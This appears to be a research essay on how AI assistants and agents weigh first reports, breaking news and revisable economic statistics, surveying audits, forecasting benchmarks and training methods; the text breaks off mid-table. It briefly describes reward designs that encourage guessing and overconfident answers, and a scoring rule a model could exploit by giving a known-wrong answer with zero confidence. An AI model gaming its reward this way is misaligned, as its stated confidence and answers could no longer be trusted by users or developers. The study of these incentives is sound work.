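Fast-moving stories caused some of the worst results. Excluding sourcing problems, 47 per cent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The earthquake happened in late March, so by the time of the audit two months of articles with different tolls were online. An assistant had to find the latest toll and ideally give its date. The 47 per cent includes missing context and other faults, so it isn't the share of answers that gave a wrong number.

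The assistants refused to answer 17 of a larger set of 3,113 questions, or about 0.5 per cent, down from 3 per cent in an earlier BBC audit.

There are reasons to treat the headline figure with some care. The prompts asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have produced sourcing errors that an ordinary question would not. The judges also worked for organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. The figure is also old, though the EBU was still citing it in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), more than a year after the assistants gave the answers. In the BBC's part of the research, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51 to 37 per cent between the two audits.

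A newer British project suggests that chatbots still give out-of-date answers. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive political questions. But some answers presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. An audit that asks each question only once can't show whether an assistant's answers change from day to day.

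### Denying events that happened

Pope Francis died in April 2025, and the cardinals elected Leo XIV in May. During the EBU audit a few weeks later, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that the pope was Francis, according to the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ (2025).

A more serious case followed the US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Hours after the raid, the magazine Wired asked several assistants about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also denied it and suggested that the user had probably seen misinformation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's assistant did not make this mistake.

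Wired attributed the failure to the models' training data, which ended before the event (in September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used). Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When they asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so they concluded that the failure came from the step that decides whether to search.

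That is a reasonable reading, though it rests on one repeated question. OpenAI could have changed the search settings in between, and the companies don't disclose how this step works. Perplexity did explain its own failure, saying that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud and assigned it fewer resources. The two explanations are also compatible, because a model whose training data predates the news will still lack it if it fails to search.

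Neither explains why the assistants were so confident. A model whose training ended in 2024 would contain no record of a raid in January 2026 whether or not the raid took place. The missing record therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not have lowered the probability of the event. The assistants could have said that their information ended before the raid's reported date, and then searched.

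Healthy caution about a first report involves weighing the sources reporting the raid, which an assistant can't do without searching. This kind of denial can still look cautious, especially when the answer warns about sensational headlines. The mistake could be expensive if an agent has authority to act. For example, a purchasing agent that dismissed news of the raid would keep placing orders with Venezuelan suppliers.

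### Believing things that were false

Assistants also treat a broadcaster's reputation as evidence that a particular programme is reliable. In June 2025, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. According to the EBU, Gemini presented lines from a satirical radio segment as evidence and attributed them to Radio France.

Assistants seem to do better with well-known falsehoods. In August 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, published a test based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that six chatbots and four search engines were given 30 questions. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv. Russia had in fact shelled it, and every chatbot spotted the falsehood. *AI chatbots may be better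 than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the false stories, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse.

This looks much better than the 19 to 70 per cent that four chatbots scored on altered BBC questions. The two tests differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that propaganda claims attract fact-checks, which a search can find. Nobody had written a fact-check about the survivors of the Lake Tahoe avalanche. In its first hours, a wrong first report is more like the avalanche question, because no correction exists yet. The propaganda test is therefore weak evidence of how the same chatbots would handle such a report.

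### Statistics recalled from memory

An assistant that doesn't search can still answer questions about the economy from its training data, but those data contain several versions of the same statistic. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) studied the consequences using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet without web access. The model recalled US unemployment and inflation since 1990 closely but missed many of the quarterly swings in output growth.

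Researchers asked an AI model for the first release of each quarter's growth rate and, separately, for the fully revised figure. They then looked for the mixture of the two published figures that best matched its answers. When they asked for the revised figure, the best match was 59 per cent revised figure and 41 per cent first release. When they asked for the first release, it was 66 per cent first release and 34 per cent revised figure.

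Suppose a quarter's growth was first reported as 1 per cent and later revised to 4. A model that followed these mixtures exactly would give about 2.0 per cent as the first figure and 2.8 as the revised one, a revision of about 0.8 points instead of 3. An agent that used its memory to judge how much early growth figures change would think revisions were about a quarter of their true size, and would trust early figures too much. This pattern is an average, and single answers typically differed from the mixture by about 1.4 points.

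Information about later quarters may also have affected the model's answers. Crane and colleagues told the model to give each first-release figure without using later information. Its errors were still related to the surprise in the next quarter's growth, but only after the researchers controlled for current and past growth and forecasters' expectations. They call this evidence preliminary.

The model's recall was also worse for recent periods, with errors roughly doubling for most of the series over the year before its training data ended. An agent is most likely to need these recent figures, and agencies are most likely to revise them again. The model's recall of publication dates was also uncertain, so on a typical day it would probably have treated at least one major figure as already published when it was not.

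Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and nobody has repeated the test on the other models in this section. Newer models may recall figures more precisely, but web pages often quote a growth rate without saying which release it came from, and better recall can't recover a date that was missing from the original text. An agent that needs a particular vintage should get it from an archive.

### Estimates made before the release

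In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four agents that could search the web. In the test, LiveMacroEval, the agents estimated 16 US indicators every hour until the official figures came out, so they could not have memorised the answers. The score gives more weight to indicators whose surprises have moved share prices most. For figures published between December 2025 and May 2026, GPT-5 did about as well as the median forecast of economists surveyed by Bloomberg, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen models did somewhat worse.

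The test scored agents against the official release, so it rewards them for predicting the figure an agency publishes first. If an agency's first figures tended to be too high, the best-scoring agent's predictions would be too high as well. That suits someone trading on the announcement, but a good score shows only part of the skill needed to judge the state of the economy.

Zhao and colleagues kept GPT-5 running for five days after some of the releases, and it switched to the published number within a day. For consumer price inflation in March 2026, its answer moved from about 2.6 per cent to the official 3.3. This was correct because the question asked for the reported figure, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5 expected a revision.

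Of 7,078 explanations that GPT-5 gave for its estimates of figures covering June to August 2026, 12.1 per cent included which vintage of the data it had used. The vintage affects the growth rate that an estimate implies. If an agent expects sales of 102 this month, growth is 2 per cent when last month's figure is 100, but only about 1 per cent after the statistical agency revises it to 101.

The share is hard to interpret. The prompt had told the agents to use the most recent revision, so GPT-5 did not raise the matter unprompted. Some of the indicators, such as the unemployment rate, don't need an earlier figure as a base. GPT-5 may also have used the right vintage without saying so, or named one that it did not use. Even so, anyone auditing these estimates would usually be unable to tell from the explanation which release the agent had relied on.

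Agents can also overreact to what they find before a statistic is released. In a later trial with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Zhao and colleagues measured how far each estimate differed from the economists' forecast, on a scale based on each indicator's past surprises. A single agent's estimates differed from the forecast by 0.97 on average, while the official figures differed by 0.62. The agent got the direction of the difference right 38 per cent of the time. A team of agents, including one that checked the work, differed from the forecast by 0.26 on average and got the direction right 54 per cent of the time. The team scored slightly better than the economists' forecast, and the single agent scored worse. The trial lasted only two months, so the ranking could change with more data.

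Smaller adjustments are not always better, though, as one of GPT-5's explanations shows. The model started with output of $24,066 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and applied 1.3 per cent growth to get $24,379 billion. But 1.3 per cent was an annual rate, so one quarter of growth should have given about $24,144 billion. GPT-5 then cited "mixed signals" and wrote that it would "shave modestly" to $24,050 billion. That is below the first-quarter figure, so an adjustment meant to be mildly cautious changed the estimate from growth to decline.

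## Training agents to give revisable information its proper weight

A developer can change how much a model trusts first reports by training it further, either on worked examples or with rewards. Both approaches need a correct answer to train towards, but a statistic that changes after publication has several possible correct answers.

### Which release to train on

A model trained to predict payroll growth for May 2025 could have 139,000, 19,000 or 13,000 as its target, depending on which estimate the developer uses. A developer who waited for final figures would have no recent examples. The benchmark revision for May 2025 comes nearly two years later, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis changes its methods for measuring output only about every five years.

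Training on first releases can start at once, but its effect depends on whether the model is given the release before it answers. If the model is given the first release and rewarded for matching it, it will learn to copy the figure, giving that figure a weight of 1 regardless of how much past releases were revised. If the model has to forecast before the release, training on first releases teaches the same forecast as training on final figures, unless information available beforehand helps to predict the revision. The simplest example is a steady bias. First estimates of US output growth have been 0.35 points too low on average since 1983, so if a model learned to predict them, its forecasts of the final figure would also be about 0.35 points too low.

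*The Use and Abuse of "Real-Time" Data in Economic Forecasting* (Koenig, Dolmas and Piger, 2001) recommends training on first releases even when the forecaster cares about the final figure. A forecast's error against the final figure is the gap between the forecast and the first release, plus the later revision. If revisions are pure news, nobody could have predicted them, so they only add noise to the training targets. If a model typically misses the first payroll figure by 80,000 jobs, and revisions have the standard deviation of 106,000 measured since 2000, the model will typically miss the final figure by about 133,000. A developer who trains on final figures then needs about 2.8 times as many examples to learn the same relationship equally precisely.

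The advantage reverses if revisions are noise, because the first release then contains an error that the final figure does not. Koenig and colleagues acknowledge that tests don't always support their assumption that revisions are unpredictable. They think the predictable part is often small, because people rarely try to second-guess official figures on release. That behavior is weak evidence, since Aruoba found that professional forecasters overlooked revisions they could have predicted.

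Their advice about inputs is safer because it holds for both kinds of revision. Forecasters usually train on the latest version of a database. Clements and Galvão (2018) point out that figures from a decade ago have typically been revised many times, and recent ones only a few times or not at all. A model trained on such data is fitted to accurate figures and then applied to rough ones. Suppose that 100,000 extra jobs in the revised data go with one extra point of output growth, and that first releases should get a weight of 0.8. An extra 100,000 jobs in a first release should then raise the growth forecast by only 0.8 points, but the model would raise it by a full point, overreacting by a quarter.

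The remedy is to build each training example from the figures as they stood on the example's date. *The Use and Abuse of Real-Time Data in Economic Forecasting* (Koenig and colleagues, 2003) applies this rule to a statistical model that predicts US output growth from monthly employment, industrial production and retail sales. The model forecast better than the same model estimated in the usual way, and about as well as the Blue Chip consensus of professional forecasters. For a language model, the same rule should cover the news articles and web pages in its training examples.

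Imitating professional forecasters would not settle which release to use, because it is unclear which one they aim for. *Do forecasters target first or later releases of national accounts data?* (Clements, 2017) tested whether US forecasters' errors against the first release were related to the predictable part of the later revision, as they would be if the forecasters were aiming for the later figure. For four of five series, 14 to 30 per cent of individual forecasters seemed to give some weight to the second estimate, but there was little sign of this for output growth. That is only three to seven people per series, and the test would flag about two by chance. The abstract of the published version (Clements, 2019) mentions only consumer spending and the GDP deflator, a measure of prices.

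Yes-or-no forecasting questions also require a choice of release, and their wording often makes that choice. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about whether annual consumer price inflation will reach 4 per cent in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' March 2026 report. The answer depends on that report, whatever the bureau publishes later. The bureau seldom revises this inflation rate, so the wording does little harm. But if a question asks whether the June 2025 jobs report will show more than 100,000 new jobs in May, the answer remains "yes" even though the current figure is 13,000. A model that trains on many such questions learns to predict announcements rather than revised figures. A developer who takes questions from a prediction market should check which release settles each one.

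Turtel and colleagues' prompt tells the model to "Treat established facts in the context as true". A model could reasonably count a published payroll figure as an established fact, and so practise giving every first release full weight, as if it would never be revised.

### Imitating a Bayesian reasoner

A developer who knows how a series gets revised can calculate the best estimate and use it as the training answer. In the noisy jobs example, the answer to a first figure of 200,000 would be 180,000, whatever the final figure turned out to be. Linlu Qiu and colleagues tried this kind of training on a different task. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) describes their training and studies it further.

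In the task, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user whose preferences about price, duration, departure time and stops are hidden. The assistant then sees which flight the user prefers and tries again with new flights, for five rounds. A program that applies Bayes' rule calculates the probability of each possible set of preferences and recommends the flight with the highest expected value. Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of a language model on the program's recommendations and another on the flights the user really preferred.

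The program is sometimes wrong, but its recommendations made better training material than the true preferences did. The model trained on the recommendations agreed with the program 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the model trained on the true preferences and about the one-third expected by chance for the untrained model. This measure favours the first model, because it counts agreement with the program that model learned from. But a real advantage is also plausible, because after one round nobody can be sure which flight the user will prefer. The true answer therefore partly reflects luck, whereas the program's answer reflects only what the evidence supports. Koenig and colleagues' argument for first releases rests on the same idea.

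To test how the models reached their recommendations, Tsvilodub and colleagues then read each model's estimates of the user's preferences from its internal activity and fed them into the program's decision rule. This raised agreement from 84 to 86 per cent for the imitator, and from 69 to 78 per cent for the other model. The imitator was therefore already using its estimates well, and most of its remaining errors seem to come from the estimates themselves. Both models did worse when three of the user's choices were random, which is closer to what an agent faces when its sources are unreliable.

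Neither group trained a model on data revisions. The method would transfer most easily to statistics with long archives, where a regression can estimate how much weight an early figure deserves. For a rumour about a port closure, no program can calculate the right answer without data on how often such rumours prove true.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

When nobody can calculate the best estimate, a developer can train a model on outcomes. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces many answers, each answer is scored, and the model becomes more likely to give answers like those that scored well. For factual questions, the score is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

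Suppose a model is rewarded with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and it estimates a 70 per cent chance that a port has closed. Answering "closed" earns 0.7 points on average whether the model reports 70 per cent confidence or certainty, so the reward doesn't encourage it to report its confidence accurately. The reward also encourages guessing, because a guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing.

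Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence q and use the reward

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the *Brier score*, a proper scoring rule. The table shows the average rewards for an answer with a 70 per cent chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Right-or-wrong reward | Reward with the Brier term |
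|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.40 |

If the model states p honestly, an answer with probability p of being right earns p² on average, so the model still does best by choosing the likeliest answer. Some proper scoring rules would remove this incentive. If the second term were the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, an honest answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average. The model could do better by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it, which would earn 0.

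Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. Calibration error in the results below is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

| Training reward | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, six other tasks | Calibration error, six other tasks |
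|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After right-or-wrong training, the model's calibration error matched its share of wrong answers on both sets of tasks, as it would if the model always claimed to be certain. The Brier term largely eliminated this error on the original task and reduced it on the others. A second model trained to rate the first one's answers did nearly as well, with calibration errors of 0.07 and 0.24, so developers can also correct stated confidence after training.

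The missing paragraphs are somewhat like facts that have not arrived yet, but Damani and colleagues did not test the case where a first report fills the gap with an answer that may be wrong.

Turtel and colleagues compared five proper scoring rules by training GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions about news events. On 965 new questions, the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.186, where lower is better, and the trained versions scored between 0.165 and 0.173. Predicting 28.5 per cent for every question, the overall share of "yes" answers, would have scored 0.204. The logarithmic rule produced the lowest calibration error, 0.043, compared with 0.057 for the Brier rule and 0.110 before training. The model did not have to give an answer separate from its probability, so it could not exploit the logarithmic rule by giving a wrong answer.

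Most of these comparisons rest on one training run per rule, so small differences could be due to luck. Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier training with three random seeds. Small differences in overall performance depended on the run, but the logarithmic version's forecasts still contained less random variation, and the Brier version's still contained more information about the outcome. Less variation matters to an agent that acts on a single forecast and can't average several.

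### Forecasting one event on several dates

An agent that follows a developing story needs to revise its forecast as reports arrive. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) trains a model to do this on events from the prediction market Polymarket. On each of several dates before an event is settled, the model searches a news archive that contains only articles published by then, chooses what to read, and gives a probability for each possible outcome. Every forecast for an event receives a Brier score against the same final outcome. Over many events, the model should learn to be as confident on each date as the evidence available by then usually justifies.

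The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 1,028 events. They used a version of the Brier score that adds up the errors for all possible outcomes and ranges from 0 to 2. On new events, training on several dates per event lowered the score from 0.731 to 0.626, while training on one date per event lowered it to 0.668. Using several dates helped most when information was least complete. The benefit was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before settlement, but only 0.017 in the last three days. Part of the benefit may come from variety, because using several dates turned the 1,028 events into 3,965 different training examples.

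To find the source of the improvement, Ye and colleagues gave the untrained and trained models the same articles. The trained model's score was about 0.06 better, but it was already 0.035 better when neither model had any articles. More than half of this gain therefore came from better default probabilities rather than from reading the evidence. The trained model also found better articles, which improved the scores of several models by 0.011 to 0.016.

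A version that kept notes from one date to the next did slightly worse than one that started afresh each time. Ye and colleagues suggest this happened because the reward for each date doesn't include any benefit the notes bring later. A developer who wants an agent to use its memory to handle corrections would need to reward that later benefit.

The training algorithm can also undo the effect of a proper scoring rule. GRPO, a common algorithm, compares several answers to one question and rewards those that score above the group's average. The standard version then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose an outcome has a 70 per cent chance and the model's forecasts cluster around 70 per cent. Their scores vary only three-sevenths as much when the outcome happens as when it doesn't, so the division gives too much weight to cases where it happens. By Ye and colleagues'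 formula, training then pulls the model towards about 84 per cent, and the target keeps rising as the forecasts do. In their experiments, removing the division improved the probabilities and hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely was correct.

### Learning from revision histories

News sites often edit articles after publication, so a model can learn from archived versions which kinds of facts tend to change. For *NewsEdits 2.0*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2024) had journalists label about 9,200 pairs of old and new sentences by the reason for the edit. A model trained on these labels then labeled a much larger archive. A second model was given only the old version of an article and predicted which sentences would receive a factual update.

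This proved difficult. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed updates and false alarms, the second model scored 25, compared with 15 for GPT-4 and 41 for a former journalist. It did better on the sentences it rated most likely to change, where 74 per cent of its predictions were right.

Spangher and colleagues then gave GPT-4 old sentences and asked about details in them, some that had stayed the same and others that had probably changed. They wanted GPT-4 to decline to answer when its information was likely out of date. The table shows how often it declined.

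| Information given to GPT-4 | Unchanged details | Details likely to have changed |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0% | 0% |
| The same warning every time | 30% | 99% |
| Predicted chance of an update | 11% | 96% |
| Whether an update really occurred | 12% | 94% |

The uniform warning made GPT-4 give too little weight to details that had not changed. The accuracy figures imply that it wrongly declined about 16 per cent of the questions about these details, compared with about 4 per cent when it had the predictions. These percentages are approximate because GPT-4 also judged which questions it should have declined.

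The predictions are less useful for judging whether a first report is true, because many factual updates record a new development rather than a mistake. For example, a report that the White House was on lockdown was later updated to say it had been on lockdown for about an hour. The researchers also selected heavily edited articles, so updates were more common than in ordinary news.

A prediction of how a fact will change, such as that a death toll will rise, is also more useful to an agent than a prediction only that it will change. In a sample that Spangher and colleagues checked by hand, 28 per cent of the sentences that received a factual update contained a statistic, compared with 8 per cent of the others. A model that treated the presence of a statistic as a sign of a coming update might discount every statistic, including efficient first releases.

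### Knowing when to stop looking

In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) teach a model to stop asking questions once it has enough information by training it on pairs of nearly identical examples. They begin with simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient, and measure how often a separate model makes the right diagnosis after each answer. When an answer raises the success rate by at least 50 per cent, they use the conversation up to that point as an example of when to stop. To make the matching example, they replace the last question and answer with ones that leave the success rate below 30 per cent, and label the new conversation "continue". GPT-4o writes a reason for each decision, and the model is trained on both the decisions and the reasons.

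The pairs prevent a model from learning to stop just because a conversation is long, whatever it contains, as a model trained on ordinary examples did. Training on the pairs without written reasons raised accuracy at distinguishing the paired conversations from 57 to 85 per cent. The full method, which includes reasons, reached only 66 per cent, although it made stopping decisions less erratic over the course of a conversation. On skin conditions, which were not in the training data, the full method still did better than stopping after a fixed number of questions, but by a smaller margin.

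A developer could build similar pairs from breaking news. In one example, a second outlet confirms a port closure by calling the harbour office, while in the other it repeats the first outlet's story. Both contain two articles, so the model can't succeed by counting them. The labels would also have to reflect the value of waiting, because the same evidence may justify an order that can be cancelled but not one that can't. Liu and colleagues tested medical and mathematical problems, not reports that were later corrected.

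### Storing a reliability with each claim

A developer can also change the agent's memory without changing the model. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) describes a memory that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact. When a new claim arrives, the memory updates these probabilities according to the claim's reliability. If a fact has two possible values, a claim with a reliability of 0.9 multiplies the odds of the value it supports by 9.

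In an ordinary test of long conversations, this method worked no better than keeping the newest claim, because the conversations rarely contained unreliable claims that contradicted earlier ones. Singh then wrote 60 scenarios with conflicting claims and had a language model estimate each claim's reliability from its wording. "Confirmed" raised the estimate and "I think" lowered it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

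| Memory | Confident claims tended to be true | Confident claims were false |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted by reliability | 100 | 0 |
| Keeps the newest claim | 67 | 42 |
| Language model rereads every claim | 90 | 17 |

The weighted memory fails badly when a false claim is stated confidently, as the news at Sago was. For official statistics, the reliability recorded in an agent's memory should come from the revision record, not from a label such as "preliminary".

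Singh also tested a version in which a source's reliability limits how much its claims can count. Fifty false claims from a distrusted source could not displace a belief based on four trusted ones. The same claims did displace it when they arrived through a trusted tool, unless the memory traced them to their origin. The limit also blocked true corrections, and average accuracy fell from 100 to 54 per cent when these came from a source with a reliability of 0.3.

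The reliability scale itself can cause such errors. If a fact has two possible values, Singh's formula treats a claim with a reliability of 0.3 as evidence for the other value. That is right for a source that is usually wrong, but a source that guesses at random should get 0.5, which leaves the belief unchanged.

Successive releases of one statistic are an exception, because each replaces the one before. If the memory weighed the first three figures for May 2025 against one another, the two old ones might outweigh the correction. To prevent this, the memory has to record who published each claim and which earlier claim it replaces.

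### Which methods researchers have tried on revisable data

Only the first two methods in this table have had a direct test on information that publishers later changed.

| Method | What researchers tested it on | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Training on figures as first published | US output growth, with a statistical model | A test with language models |
| Predicting which facts will change | Edited news articles | Predictions of the direction of change |
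| Scoring forecasts on several dates | Real events and dated news | Separate results for stories that were later corrected |
| Adding a Brier term to the reward | Factual and mathematical questions | Questions whose evidence contains first reports |
| Imitating a Bayesian program | Flight recommendations | A calculated weight for each source or series |
| Paired examples of when to stop | Simulated medical interviews and mathematics | Labels that include the cost of delay |
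| Storing reliability in memory | Invented conversations and simulated attacks | Reliabilities taken from real revision records |

Forecasting on several dates is the closest of the other five. The news archive Ye and colleagues use probably contains reports that later proved wrong, but they do not show how the model handled those reports.

### Over-discounting as a training failure

Training can make an agent too sceptical if the examples contain too many corrections. Suppose one in ten of a source's reports is later corrected, but a developer builds a training set in which half are, because corrected reports make more interesting examples. The model will learn to give an ordinary report a 50 per cent chance of being true, when the correct figure is 90 per cent. A proper scoring rule won't prevent this, because 50 per cent scores best on that training set. Spangher and colleagues also balanced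 their training data, using equal numbers of sentences that did and did not receive factual updates. An agent would need to rescale such a model's probabilities before using them.

A one-sided reward has a similar effect. If a model loses points for repeating a false report but not for dismissing a true one, it will score highest by accepting very few reports.

A better mix would include series with the same label but different revision records. In the table below, true monthly job gains average 100,000 with a standard deviation of 100,000, and every first release is 200,000 and labelled "preliminary".

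| Revision record | Best estimate | Estimate with a fixed weight of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure news | 200,000 | 180,000 |
| Noise with a standard deviation of 50,000 | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| Noise with a standard deviation of 100,000 | 150,000 | 180,000 |
| News, but first figures are 20,000 too low on average | 220,000 | 180,000 |

The training data should include all four kinds of series, because a model that discounted every preliminary figure by the same amount would appear perfect on the second kind and make errors only on the other three. Each example has to include the revision record, because nothing else distinguishes the kinds. The developer should also shuffle the names of the series so that the model can't memorise which ones to trust. Training examples about breaking news need a similar mix, with true and false reports in realistic proportions, copies as well as independent confirmations,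 and some decisions in which waiting loses money. None of the studies described here trained a model on such a mix.

An agent trained only on outcomes would learn these differences slowly. If news revisions have a standard deviation of 50,000 jobs, needlessly discounting a figure by a fifth adds only about 3,000 jobs to the typical error. That difference would take about 140 monthly releases, or nearly 12 years, to reach twice its standard error. A developer could instead simulate thousands of series and calculate the best estimate for each, as Qiu and colleagues did for flights, and keep the real vintages to check whether what the agent learns carries over to real data.

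## Testing whether an agent discounts correctly

Economists use a regression to test whether a statistical agency's first figures contain predictable errors, and the same regression can test an AI agent. Researchers have tried similar regressions on language models, but the version for first reports is a proposal. The tests of labels, actions and repairs that follow it are also proposals, which build on parts of earlier experiments.

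### A regression for agents

Before a figure comes out, the tester records what the agent expects. After the release, the tester asks for the agent's best estimate of the revised figure and says which later release will settle the question. (An agent asked only for "May job growth" could reasonably repeat the published number.) Once the revised figure is out, the tester calculates

surprise = first figure − expected figure

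error = revised figure − agent's estimate

for each period and regresses the error on the surprise. The slope should be zero. If it isn't, the agent could have improved its estimates with a number it already had.

When the right weight is k and the agent uses w, the slope is k − w. In the noisy jobs series, the right weight is 0.8. Suppose the agent expected 100,000 jobs and the first figure is 200,000. An agent that uses a weight of 1 estimates 200,000, but the revised figure will be 180,000 on average. Its error is −20,000 on a surprise of 100,000, so the slope is −0.2. An agent that uses 0.5 estimates 150,000, and its slope is +0.3. Mankiw and Shapiro's regression of revisions on first figures is similar, but it uses the published figure in place of the agent's estimate.

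| Weight the agent uses | Slope on the noisy series | Slope on a pure news series |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for everything | −0.2 | 0 |
| 0.8 for everything | 0 | +0.2 |
| 0.5 for everything | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| 0.8 for noise, 1 for news | 0 | 0 |

The tester needs both noisy series and news series. Otherwise an agent would pass by treating every first figure the same way, either marking it down by a fifth if all the series are noisy or accepting it unchanged if they are all news. The tester also has to run a separate regression for each kind. In an equal mixture of the two jobs series, an agent that used 0.875 for everything would get a combined slope of exactly zero, because its errors on the two kinds would cancel.

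The regression needs fewer observations than a comparison of typical errors. If news revisions have a standard deviation of 50,000 jobs, the slope of +0.2 reaches twice its standard error after about 34 releases, compared with about 140 for the difference in typical errors. For real payrolls, with revisions of 106,000 and surprises of about 80,000, the same slope would take about 176 months, or nearly 15 years, to reach that threshold. Payroll revisions also cluster, so those months provide less evidence than 176 independent months would. A tester who wants an answer sooner needs simulated series or many real ones of the same kind.

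An agent with a slope of zero can still have a steady bias, which appears in the regression's constant. It may also misjudge how uncertain it is. To check this, the tester can ask the agent for a range that should contain the revised figure 90 per cent of the time and count how often it does.

### Related tests of language models

In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a similar regression on Qwen3-32B. The model saw 40 past values of a random series and forecast the next two, then saw one more value and forecast again, for 40 rounds. They regressed each forecast error on how much the model had just changed its forecast. The slopes ranged from −0.46, for series whose past values contained no information about the next one, to −0.26, for series in which every change was permanent. A slope of −0.46 means that when the model raised its forecast by one point, the outcome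 fell 0.46 points short of the new forecast on average, so the model was overreacting. After they trained the model on the best possible forecasts, the slopes were between −0.07 and −0.03 and not distinguishable from zero.

The result may not hold for stronger models. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) used questions from the same experiment on human forecasters and found that large, advanced models were mostly rational, while smaller ones made human-like mistakes. Both studies gave the models accurate values that were never revised, so the tests measure how far a model extends a recent pattern, not how much it trusts a source.

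*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses a regression that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If an agent expects to be more confident tomorrow, it already has a reason to be more confident today, so a rational agent's current belief should not predict the direction of its next change. The Martingale Score is the slope from regressing the change in belief on the starting belief. A score of 0.10 means that a belief that starts 10 percentage points higher rises by one point more, on average, with each step of reasoning.

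He and colleagues tested six models on forecasting questions, debates about values and decisions on whether to accept academic papers. GPT-4o, one of the six, also served as the judge, rating how strongly each step of the reasoning supported a conclusion. When the models reasoned alone, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt, which means they tended to become more confident in whatever they first thought. The score averaged 0.04 on forecasting and 0.10 on the debates. On forecasting, scores further from zero were associated with less accurate probabilities.

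The experiment covered what models do with their own reasoning and left new outside evidence to later work, but the score could also be applied to corrections. If an agent gives first reports too much weight, later reports will tend to pull its belief back, and the slope will be negative.

An agent that never changes its mind gets a perfect Martingale Score of zero, because its changes are all zero. The regression on revised figures would reveal this failure, with a slope of +0.8 on the noisy series and +1 on the news series. The Martingale Score is therefore most useful for stories that never get a definitive answer, as a supplement to tests on stories that do.

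### Changing only the label

In a matched pair, the agent sees the same figure in two separate sessions that differ only in whether it is labeled "preliminary" or "final." Without other information, the agent can reasonably trust the final figure more, because figures labeled "final" usually change less. The tester therefore has to include a revision record, such as 60 earlier figures from the same stage of publication and the value each one eventually took, so that the label gives the agent no additional information about how much the figure is likely to change.

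The pairing resembles real cases. The third US estimate of growth in early 2022, −1.6 per cent, was called "final", but agencies keep revising such figures for years.

For a first figure of 200,000 and an expected figure of 100,000, the right answers are:

| Record shown to the agent | Labelled "preliminary" | Labelled "final" |
|---|---|---|
| Pure news | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Noise with a standard deviation of 50,000 | 180,000 | 180,000 |

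An agent that follows the label and ignores the record would answer 180,000 in the first column and 200,000 in the second. It would be right in two of the four cells, and the average of its four answers would be correct, so the tester has to compare answers between cells. The answer should change by 20,000 between the two rows of a column and stay the same across each row.

Jhang's experiment with "someone said that" also changed a single phrase, but it had no record that determined the right answer. The order of the text affects some models' answers, so the tester should also vary where the label and the record appear.

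### Testing the action as well as the estimate

An agent can give the right estimate and still act too early or too late. A tester can check for this by putting the agent in charge of a simulated purchasing system and varying the reliability of the report and the options available. The table uses the payoffs from the port example, where a cancelled order costs $40,000, a mistaken ordinary order costs $200,000, and waiting loses $40,000 of the gain from a true report.

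| Chance that the report is true | Options | Best choice | Lost by always waiting | Lost by always ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Ordinary order or wait | Wait | $0 | $32,000 |
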